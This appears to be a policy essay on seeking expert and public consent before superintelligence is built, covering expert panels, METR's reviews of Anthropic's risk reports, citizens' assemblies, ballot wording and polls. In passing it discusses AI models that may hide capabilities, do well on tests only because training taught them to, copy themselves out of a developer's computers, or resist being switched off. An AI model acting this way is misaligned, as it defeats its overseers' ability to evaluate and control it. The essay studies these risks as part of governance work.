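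About 140 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. They sorted experiments by estimated danger and matched each class to a level of containment, which could include using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They proposed postponing the most dangerous experiments. On the last day nearly everyone approved the statement by a show of hands, with a handful against. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding rules for the research it funded. The feared epidemics did not occur, and officials later relaxed the rules.

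Asilomar shows that specialists can agree on restraint while still unsure of the danger. But it is a poor model of consent, because the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and most of those who set the conditions for resuming the work wanted to resume it.

The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Many of life's molecules have two possible mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems, predators and many antibiotics work by recognising molecular shapes, so they might fail to stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the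 wild with little to check them.

The researchers thought that building a mirror organism would take at least a decade. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. They published a 299-page technical report and proposed that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build one. They did not object to mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

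Scientists discussed the warning at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, then at conferences in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium the same year. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms are still a distant prospect and that broad restrictions would block useful research.

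Much of the disagreement is now about where research should stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help drug developers but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the threats it considered in setting its Doomsday Clock and noted that governments still had not agreed on a plan.

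Both groups depended on their reputations and on public funders, who could refuse to pay. Mirror life was also easy to give up, since few careers and little money depended on it. AI developers have private money and expect enormous profits, so their own specialists are less likely to stop the work, and an outside panel has to do more of the vetting.

### Choosing the examiners

A panel on superintelligence would need people who understand how developers train and test frontier models. It would also need specialists in computer security, biological weapons and risk analysis, because the danger may lie in what a system could do outside the laboratory. Company employees should give evidence and answer questions, but they shouldn't judge their employers' projects. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a reasonable minimum: evaluators should hold no equity in the company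 they examine and should not depend on it financially.

Neither developers nor any single government should have a part in appointing the panel. One model is the 40-member scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, on which no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Its remit excludes military AI, which a consent rule would need to cover. National academies of science could instead nominate a few hundred qualified people and draw the panel from them by lot, which would make it hard for anyone to pack it.

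Even a panel without financial ties may have a narrow outlook. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the study of existential risk grew out of an unusual set of values they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism, the hope that technology will produce beings better than humans, and the belief that the far future matters most. They point out that under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect few people would see the two as equivalent.

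These values affect the advice as well as the definitions. Cremer and Kemp note that in *The Precipice*, Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next century, yet recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delay, a moratorium or democratic control. Someone who did not long for a high-technology future might have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same estimate. Cremer and Kemp consider it "highly risky to grant privileged influence" over humanity's fate to so few people.

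An expert panel would have less room to impose a vision of the future if it estimated only the chance that everyone dies and left voters to judge the benefits. Cremer and Kemp themselves recommend studying the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having, and they accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, whatever else they disagree about. Limiting the panel in this way answers their concern better than saying that scholars only advise and others decide. They anticipate that argument and reply that the field's ideas have already reached the UN Secretary-General and a British prime minister.

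Assessors still have to choose which scenarios to examine and how seriously to take a danger that nobody has observed. Cremer and Kemp distrust long speculative stories about how AI might kill everyone, while others think it reckless to ignore a danger because it is hard to measure. The panel should include people with each of these views, as well as both sceptics of extinction risk and those who fear it most. Each member should state their assumptions on the record.

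### What evaluators can see at AI companies

Outsiders already examine some AI companies' safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals at odds with what the developers intended. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that severe unknown misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". Others concern the safeguards that should limit the harm if a model is misaligned. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there would be a 34% chance that at least one was wrong. Since some claims are backups for others, one wrong claim may not undermine the overall safety argument, but a reviewer has to work out which ones would.

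Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A vote on superintelligence would concern a more capable successor, so voters could take no reassurance from a low risk that rests on limited capabilities.

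The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict on an earlier Anthropic report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report. The report relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. If METR had published only its verdict, readers would not have learned how weak the original case was.

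The companies have since offered evaluators better terms. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff access close to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says this includes company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

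| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or cut any part |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

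Redaction can matter a great deal even without a veto. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

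Evaluators can see a different assessment in private from the one a company publishes. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it "plausible" in the private version that the overall figure was higher than two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

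Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside a bank. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that some have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR discloses. METR's published criticisms show that it is willing to contradict its host. But METR has also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it objects to redactions, and a statutory panel should not have to worry about that.

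A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good test results may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the tests. Experts don't yet have agreed standards for judging this risk, as auditors do for checking accounts. Cotra therefore wants the evidence made public so that many people can argue over it. Anthropic replies that publishing some of it would help criminals or competitors.

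Both concerns are legitimate, and someone other than the company should settle them. A consent rule could give the panel all the material and let a court or a security-cleared official decide on each proposed redaction. METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and a panel needs both versions to tell voters whether the redactions are misleading. If the panel's conclusion depends on evidence that voters can't see, it should tell them so. A levy on all developers could pay for the work.

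### Measuring a scientific consensus

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a "broad scientific consensus" on safety. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues shows some of the obstacles to finding one by polling researchers. Its 2,778 respondents were about 15% of those invited. They gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the same odds on full automation of every occupation only by 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, so the wording of the question moved the answer by 69 years. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before.

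Expertise in building AI is also different from expertise in its dangers. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI professionals, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Cremer and Kemp similarly doubt that an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers can establish whether AI is an existential risk.

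In another survey, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, about 70% of respondents opposed halting research on human-level AI until there was a way to control it fully. This is an opinion about policy, and it doesn't show how large respondents think the risk is. A researcher might think the danger considerable and still oppose a halt.

Surveys can therefore show whether a field is divided, but not whether a particular design is safe. To judge that, a panel of experts must all study the same proposal in depth. Each member could privately estimate the probability that the design is safe, read the others' reasons and then revise the estimate. Keeping the first estimates private stops junior members from copying famous colleagues. The panel should also split some of the testing among teams that use different methods, so that one faulty test doesn't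 mislead everyone.

The panel also needs a rule for turning 40 estimates into a pass or a fail. Suppose 32 members put the risk at one in a million and eight put it at 10%. The median is one in a million, and it would be the same whatever the eight dissenters said. The average is about 2%, and almost all of that comes from the dissenters. Even a single estimate of 10% would keep the average at or above 0.25% if the other 39 members put the risk at zero.

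Counting how many experts put the risk below a fixed limit avoids both extremes. The rule might let a proposal go to a public vote only if at least three quarters of the panel put the risk below one in 10,000. This limit has to be higher than the one-in-a-million risk that makes a vote necessary, or no proposal that passed the panel would need a vote. A risk below the limit could still mean up to 800,000 expected deaths, so elected representatives or the public should set the limit in advance, not the panel. In the example, 32 of 40 experts is enough, and voters would learn that the other eight, who had seen all the evidence, put the chance of extinction at one in ten.

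Under this rule, 11 panel members could keep a question from billions of voters, so the panel's refusals, like the voters' own, should expire on a fixed date. A newly drawn panel would then reconsider the question, starting with the evidence that the objectors had said would change their minds.

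## Putting the question to the public

A proposal that passed the expert panel would go to the public next, and somebody would have to decide how to ask. The main procedures differ in who answers and in whether the answer can count as consent or only as advice:

| Procedure | Who takes part | Time | Cost | What the result can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Every adult who chooses to vote | About a year | About £16 billion worldwide, at British prices | Broad consent |
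| Citizens' assembly | Usually 100 to 150 people chosen by lot | Two to nine months | A few million euros | Advice |
| Vote of a parliament | Elected legislators | A day to several years | Little extra | Authority to act for that country's voters |
| Treaty ratification | Governments, usually with their parliaments | One year to several decades | Mostly officials' time | Consent of states |
| Online consultation | Anyone with access who chooses to answer | A week to a few months | Little per person | Advice |

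Britain spent about £129 million on its 2016 referendum, or £2.80 for each registered voter. At that price, asking the world's 5.6 billion adults would cost about £16 billion, or £2 for each person the decision would endanger. India's 2024 general election, in which 642 million people voted over about six weeks, shows that very large votes are possible. But no world body has the power to hold a referendum, so each country would have to put the same question to its own people.

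Parliaments can decide much faster than a public vote can be held. The House of Commons debated and approved the invasion of Iraq in a single day in March 2003, two days before it began. But legislators can act only for their own voters.

Treaties can apply across many countries, but how quickly they take effect depends on who can block them. The Paris climate agreement came into force less than 11 months after its adoption. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. Some of the governments that a treaty commits were also never elected. A treaty is therefore a poor substitute for asking people, though it is a good way for states to agree on a consent rule in advance.

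None of this has happened in the United States. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the White House accord and the threats of regulation around it as choices the administration made without legislation, a transparent process or a public vote.

### Why an assembly can only advise

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate, and then make a recommendation or a decision. According to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, there have been more than 1,000 worldwide, and governments and other organisations use them to inform their decisions.

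Members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence that hardly anyone else hears. Their verdict is therefore an estimate of what other people would say if they knew as much, which makes it hypothetical consent for everyone else. The estimate can be far from what the public says. In British Columbia, a citizens' assembly backed a new electoral system by 146 to 7, or 95%, but the system won 57.7% of the vote in the 2005 referendum.

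A small group is also an imprecise sample. If 60% of the world's adults favoured a launch, a random group of 100 would still contain a two-thirds majority for it about 9% of the time. With 1,000 members the chance would fall to about one in 100,000, but that many people can't easily deliberate together.

Governments can also adopt only some of the advice they receive. France's climate convention of 2019–20 brought together 150 people for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lot, puts the share now in policy at more than 60%. In 2021 the French news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about 10% unaltered. Much of the gap depends on whether weakened proposals are counted.

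Ireland found a better use for citizens' assemblies, which was to shape proposals that voters then accepted or rejected. Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly* credits them with leading to the referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. On abortion, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended a change, a parliamentary committee examined it, parliament passed a bill to amend the constitution, and two thirds of voters approved the amendment in 2018.

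### The global assemblies of 2021 and 2026

In 2021, civil society groups organised the Global Assembly, the first worldwide citizens' assembly, on the climate and ecological crisis. An algorithm picked 100 points on a map of the world, local organisations looked for candidates near each point, and the organisers chose among them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the final group roughly matched the world's population by age, gender, education and views on climate change. Ninety-eight people took part in 20 online sessions, supported by more than 50 staff, according to the assembly's published session plans.

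Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the experiment in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, but they were frank about what went wrong. Members met for 68 hours over 11 weeks, under very unequal conditions. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her translator, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Some members who started work early went short of sleep. Others relied on translation to and from English, which varied in quality.

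Many members also treated the assembly as a course, with the facilitators as teachers and experts' recorded talks as the main source of knowledge. They had little chance to question the speakers. In the discussions that Curato and colleagues analysed, hardly anyone doubted climate change or challenged economic growth. An assembly on superintelligence run this way would mostly repeat the views of whoever chose the experts.

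The question also narrowed the discussion. It asked members how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way", which assumed that humanity should address it. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process* says that an expert committee chose the question.

The members presented their declaration on the first day of COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, although their sessions continued for nearly seven more weeks. The UN Secretary-General endorsed the project, but no government had commissioned it, so nobody had a duty to respond. The organisers accepted that its effect on the conference was limited.

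*Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a global citizens' assembly can fail. Those in power can ignore it if it has no firm links to them, or capture it if the links are too tight. The 2021 assembly was closer to being ignored than captured.

Its successor was better connected to the UN climate talks. COP30, held under Brazil's presidency in 2025, launched a Citizens' Track through which a global assembly would feed into the talks from 2026, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. Between January and March 2026, 105 people from 60 countries and territories spent 42 hours discussing food and climate change. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*, they had to decide what changes, "if any", the world's food system needed. Members could therefore answer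 that nothing should change, which the 2021 question had not allowed.

The lottery slightly over-represented regions that climate change threatens, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. In a small way, this gives more say to people with more at stake. The organisers shared the results with policymakers and journalists in London in June. Reaching policymakers is some progress on 2021, but it is still far from changing a decision.

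Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the new permanent assembly planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026, but it spent those months on food. In September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI, a separate campaign that the assembly supports, was still designing local discussions. If superintelligence may be only a few years away, organisers who wait for a proposal before setting up a way to consult the public will be too late.

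### What the companies have tried

AI companies have more money than civil society groups and can reach far more people. In 2022 Meta worked with Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, to gather nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for small online group discussions about bullying in virtual reality. Meta ran two more community forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people, on questions such as how chatbots should treat users' data. It recruited participants at random but chose the topics itself and kept the power to make the decisions.

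The 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project came closer to changing a product. About 1,000 Americans, recruited to resemble the adult population, proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on each other's proposals. Anthropic turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution and trained a model on it. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own constitution. Yet a small internal team, with help from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

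OpenAI held a competition in 2023 for ways to collect public views on AI, and funded 10 teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. These trials show that thousands of strangers can hold a useful discussion online. But none of them asked a question whose answer could have stopped a company's work, so they don't show that a company would obey an unwelcome answer.

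### Landemore's three tiers

Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who helped to oversee a French citizens' convention. In August 2026 she proposed using the companies' reach for a worldwide consultation on what AI should be for and who should govern it. With several years to spare, she would start with in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible. Since there may not be time, she suggests working in three tiers:

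1. AI models ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and what it should never do. Within months, the models draft a short statement that most people could accept and show where regions disagree.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier drafts.

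If time runs out, there is at least a draft. If it doesn't, the slower tiers take over.

Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first tier. The people who answered might be unrepresentative, so the text would have "limited legitimacy". ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, but that is about one person in eight, and people who dislike AI are presumably less likely to be among them. The models would not edit the text neutrally either. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. They also covered a narrower range of moral views than people hold around the world. It would also be hard to see how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. Having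 several models debate each other would leave a better record, but a few companies would still control them all.

She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. This is a fair defence of an imperfect statement of principles, which people can revise, but not of an imperfect vote to launch superintelligence, because a fatal mistake would leave no one to correct it.

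Landemore doesn't claim that the result would bind anyone. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. The first two tiers would therefore be advisory. They would still be valuable, because they would let people shape the options before anyone wrote a ballot paper, an opportunity Hansson found missing from informed consent.

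Others are trying similar mixtures. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a Seoul district where 50 residents chosen by lot discussed climate policy while AI sorted and summarised comments from other citizens. It also describes Habermolt, a system built in Singapore that gives each user an AI agent to argue for them in online debates. Users can read what the agent said and correct it. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise AI simulations that replace real participation. They are clearly right when it comes to consent. An agent that predicts its user's vote, however accurately, supplies only hypothetical consent, so people have to cast the final vote themselves.

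### An assembly that no company or government controls

The August plan depends on AI companies to start the process, although Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly. But in September she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, called for a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier companies and national governments (Landemore and Tang, 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*).

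By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said they wanted to slow down and had promised outside evaluators close access to their systems. Landemore and Tang think each side in the race would slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. Evaluators could show whether a company was keeping its word. But a rival government has little reason to believe the evaluators if the companies bring them in and set the limits they judge by. A slowdown therefore also needs a witness that every party trusts.

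An assembly independent of governments would be more credible in both Washington and Beijing, but the 2021 assembly was also independent, and governments were free to ignore it. An assembly can stay independent without leaving governments free to ignore it if they accept duties towards it but gain no control over it. For example, they could agree in advance to put its question to a vote, while leaving its members, experts and agenda to others. A fund that no single donor dominated could pay for the assembly.

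### What to ask an assembly

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to working out what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging whether institutions acted properly. Xiyue considers them badly suited to finding out why an AI system has malfunctioned, which takes specialists, speed and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share.

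Deciding who should handle an emergency is harder. If a model had copied itself out of its developer's computers, nobody could wait 11 weeks for an assembly to report, but leaving everything to officials would give them unlimited discretion. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set the limits beforehand. It might let officials shut down a data centre without permission, provided they publish their reasons within 30 days.

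Under a consent rule, an assembly could propose the highest risk at which the expert panel may send a proposal to a vote. After a vote, a new assembly could check whether developers and officials had kept to the terms of the vote. Assembly members should be able to question the panel in person, because the experts' values affect which scenarios they study. The recorded talks of 2021 made such questioning difficult.

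An assembly also disbands when its work is done. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on short-lived bodies chosen by lot and should look at lasting publics. In a worldwide vote, parties, unions, churches and newspapers would do most of the arguing, and an assembly's report would be one contribution among many.

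### Writing the question

The wording of a question can change the answer. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. The safer option was chosen by 72% of people when they were told that "200 people will be saved", but by 22% when they were told that 400 would die. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes five American polls from 2026, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

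Britain's Electoral Commission tests referendum questions on voters because the wording can influence their answers. Before Scotland's 2014 vote, it advised against "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" because the first three words encouraged people to answer yes. Before the 2016 vote on European Union membership, it objected to a question that mentioned only remaining, and the final version also mentioned leaving.

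Suppose the vote takes place in 2031. The ballot paper might read:

> Developers want to build AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. It might cure many fatal diseases. It might also kill everyone. Of 40 independent examiners, 32 put the chance of that below 1 in 10,000, and eight put it at 1 in 10.
>
> Should the world allow licensed developers to start building this AI in 2034 or 2035?
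>
> **Yes**, if a second vote in 2033 confirms it
>
> **No**, keep the ban until the next vote in 2036

| Words | What they decide |
|---|---|
| "the world" | The answer applies everywhere, so no government can permit what the vote refused. |
| "allow" | Voters give permission and order nobody to build. "Is it safe?" would ask them to do the examiners' job. |
| "licensed developers" | Permission covers only those who accept inspection, including armies. "Developers" alone would cover anyone. |
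| "start building" | The vote comes before the system exists. "Release" would let a company build it and keep it in-house. |
| "this AI" | The description counts, whatever name a company gives its product. |
| "essentially all" | A system still counts if it fails at a few tasks. With "all", a developer could escape the rule by leaving it bad at one. |
| "might" (twice) | The hope and the danger get the same verb. "Will cure" beside "could kill" would favour a yes. |
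| "32" and "eight" | Voters see the dissent. "Most examiners think the risk is tiny" would hide a warning of 1 in 10. |
| "in 2034 or 2035" | Permission lapses if nobody starts by the end of 2035. |
| "if a second vote in 2033 confirms it" | One yes is not enough. |
| "until the next vote in 2036" | A no is a pause, so people who would rather wait 20 years can vote no without choosing a permanent ban. |

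The word "greatly" in the draft needs a legal definition, with tests for whether a system meets it. "Kill everyone" leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to machines. To cover that, the ballot would have to mention it and the examiners would have to estimate its probability. Opponents would also have good reason to contest the choice to mention diseases but not lost jobs.

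Neither developers nor governments should therefore decide the final wording. A citizens' assembly could write it, and an independent commission could test it on ordinary readers in every language on the ballot. Ireland's experience in 2024 is a reason to protect the finished text from later editing. An assembly there had recommended that the constitution oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care. The government instead proposed an amendment under which the state would only "strive" to support care, and 74% of voters rejected it. Some opposed any change and others thought the new wording too weak, but the vote count does not show how many held each view.

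## Checking that the consent is real

A ballot can be well written and still produce a yes that isn't consent. Voters may have misjudged the danger, been afraid to refuse, or changed their minds a few months later. Before anyone acts on a yes, a body independent of the developers and governments involved should establish five things:

| What must be true | How to test it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
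| Voters answered the question at issue | Give random groups different fair wordings | A change of wording moves the result across the threshold |
| They understood the risk | Quiz a random sample on what the examiners found | The proposal passes only because of people who fail the quiz |
| All were eligible and counted once | Trace a random sample of names on the roll to living people, and compare ballots with voters | Names nobody can trace, or more ballots than voters |
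| They were free to refuse | Survey people by a method that hides each answer | The official yes vote is far above the survey's |
| They still hold the view | Interview the same people again months later | Many have switched, even if the total has hardly moved |

Signing up for a chatbot passes none of these checks. Few real elections would pass all of them comfortably, so opponents of a launch could use them as a hidden veto. To prevent that, the checkers should publish the pass marks before the vote, and a failed check should lead to a new vote on a fixed date.

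### What polls have found about superintelligence

No country has voted on superintelligence, so the best available evidence comes from opinion polls. In the best-known figure, 64% of American adults surveyed said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. The figure comes from a survey of 2,000 people in autumn 2025, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports in full. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", rated arguments for and against it, and chose how its development should proceed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who said nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would wait for confirmation that it was safe and controllable.

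The Future of Life Institute, which released the poll, instead emphasised in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that only 5% of respondents supported the status quo. These respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible". About 11% more preferred normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the status quo. The institute reported that its president, Max Tegmark, then told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure that counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent.

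The 30% who said never are the biggest obstacle to a launch. If none of them changed their minds, a proposal would need yes votes from nearly all other Americans to reach two thirds.

Several later polls also come from groups that campaign for limits on AI or study how to regulate it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) tested a sentence similar to the Statement on Superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording and results of a June poll. Common Dreams reports that in September the firm Data for Progress asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Bryson Gillette survey from the same month.

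| Poll | Sample | Proposal or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety, "with strong public support" | 69% agreed, 9% disagreed, 24% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | No AI "smarter than humans" until companies "can demonstrate they can control them" | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
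| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% in favour, 25% against |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans "at nearly everything" | 58% opposed |

In Britain, ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) found 60% support for prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. ControlAI, which campaigns for such rules, worked on the survey with the polling company YouGov. An earlier British survey by the Center for Data Innovation (2024) found that 21% thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea, while 40% had not known that leading companies were trying to create it.

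These polls are good evidence that most people in the United States and Britain have not consented to the present race. But the two countries have only about 5% of the world's people, and none of the polls included a question about approving a launch that independent examiners had cleared. Many respondents may also hold their opinions only weakly. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

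### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute offered the same likely voters two choices involving a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's. The ban would last until research proved such systems safe, and its wording was almost identical each time:

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
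| Mandatory safety guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters prefer a ban or that 66% prefer something else. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the first result as a rejection of no rules more than a call for prohibition. That seems right, but the guardrails option promised measures to prevent AI "from evading human control", which nobody knows how to guarantee for superintelligence. People who choose that option have not agreed to what they would actually get.

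The February poll has other weaknesses. Its sentence combined scientific consensus with public support, so respondents who wanted only one could not say so. They had also just chosen one statement from each of six pairs, several of which contrasted human control with faster progress. The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, although many people might want only the pause.

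A checker can look for these effects by giving random groups different versions of the ballot question that both campaigns accept as fair. If 70% approve one version and 60% approve another, a two-thirds majority for the first depends on its wording.

### Why 68% may not be two thirds

Even a perfectly worded poll may be too small to confirm that support has reached a threshold. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people say yes, the 95% interval for support in the whole population is approximately

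*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 68% of 1,000 people say yes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 71%, which includes values below two thirds. Common Dreams reported that more than two thirds of American voters agreed with the bill in the September poll, but with 1,300 respondents, a 68% result has an interval of about 65.5% to 70.5%.

A designer who cares only whether support is above two thirds can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645. For a result of 68% to pass, the sample must be at least

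1.645² × 0.68 × 0.32 / (0.68 − 0.6667)² ≈ 3,300

Even with a sample that size, a poll will fail the test about half the time if true support is 68%, because about half of all samples will show less than 68%. A 90% chance of passing would require about 10,600 people.

Real polls need more people still, because pollsters give extra weight to groups that are under-represented in the sample, which makes the results less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67, which means that its survey needed 1.67 times as many people as a simple random sample for the same precision. The samples would then have to be:

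| Aim | Simple random sample | With a design effect of 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| A result of 68% just passes | 3,300 | 5,500 |
| A 90% chance of passing if true support is 68% | 10,600 | 17,700 |

The Future of Life Institute's February poll of 1,004 people had a reported margin of error of 4.7 points. By the simple formula, a random sample of about 435 people would have the same margin.

None of this corrects for people who choose not to answer. If supporters of a launch are 10% more likely to respond than opponents, a population that is 65% in favour will appear to be 67% in favour, no matter how many people the pollsters reach. This bias is a particular worry with panels that people choose to join, which is where the AI Policy Institute recruited. A poll can therefore raise doubts about a close vote but can't replace a vote.

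### Whether voters understood the risk

Asking people whether they understand AI is a poor way to find out. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among people who got at least 12 of 16 answers right, 72% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is confirmed safe, or that nobody should ever develop it, compared with 49% of those who got seven or fewer right. But people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were among the most likely to support unrestricted development. The gap between high and low scorers doesn't prove that learning about AI makes people more cautious, because the high scorers were also older and better educated.

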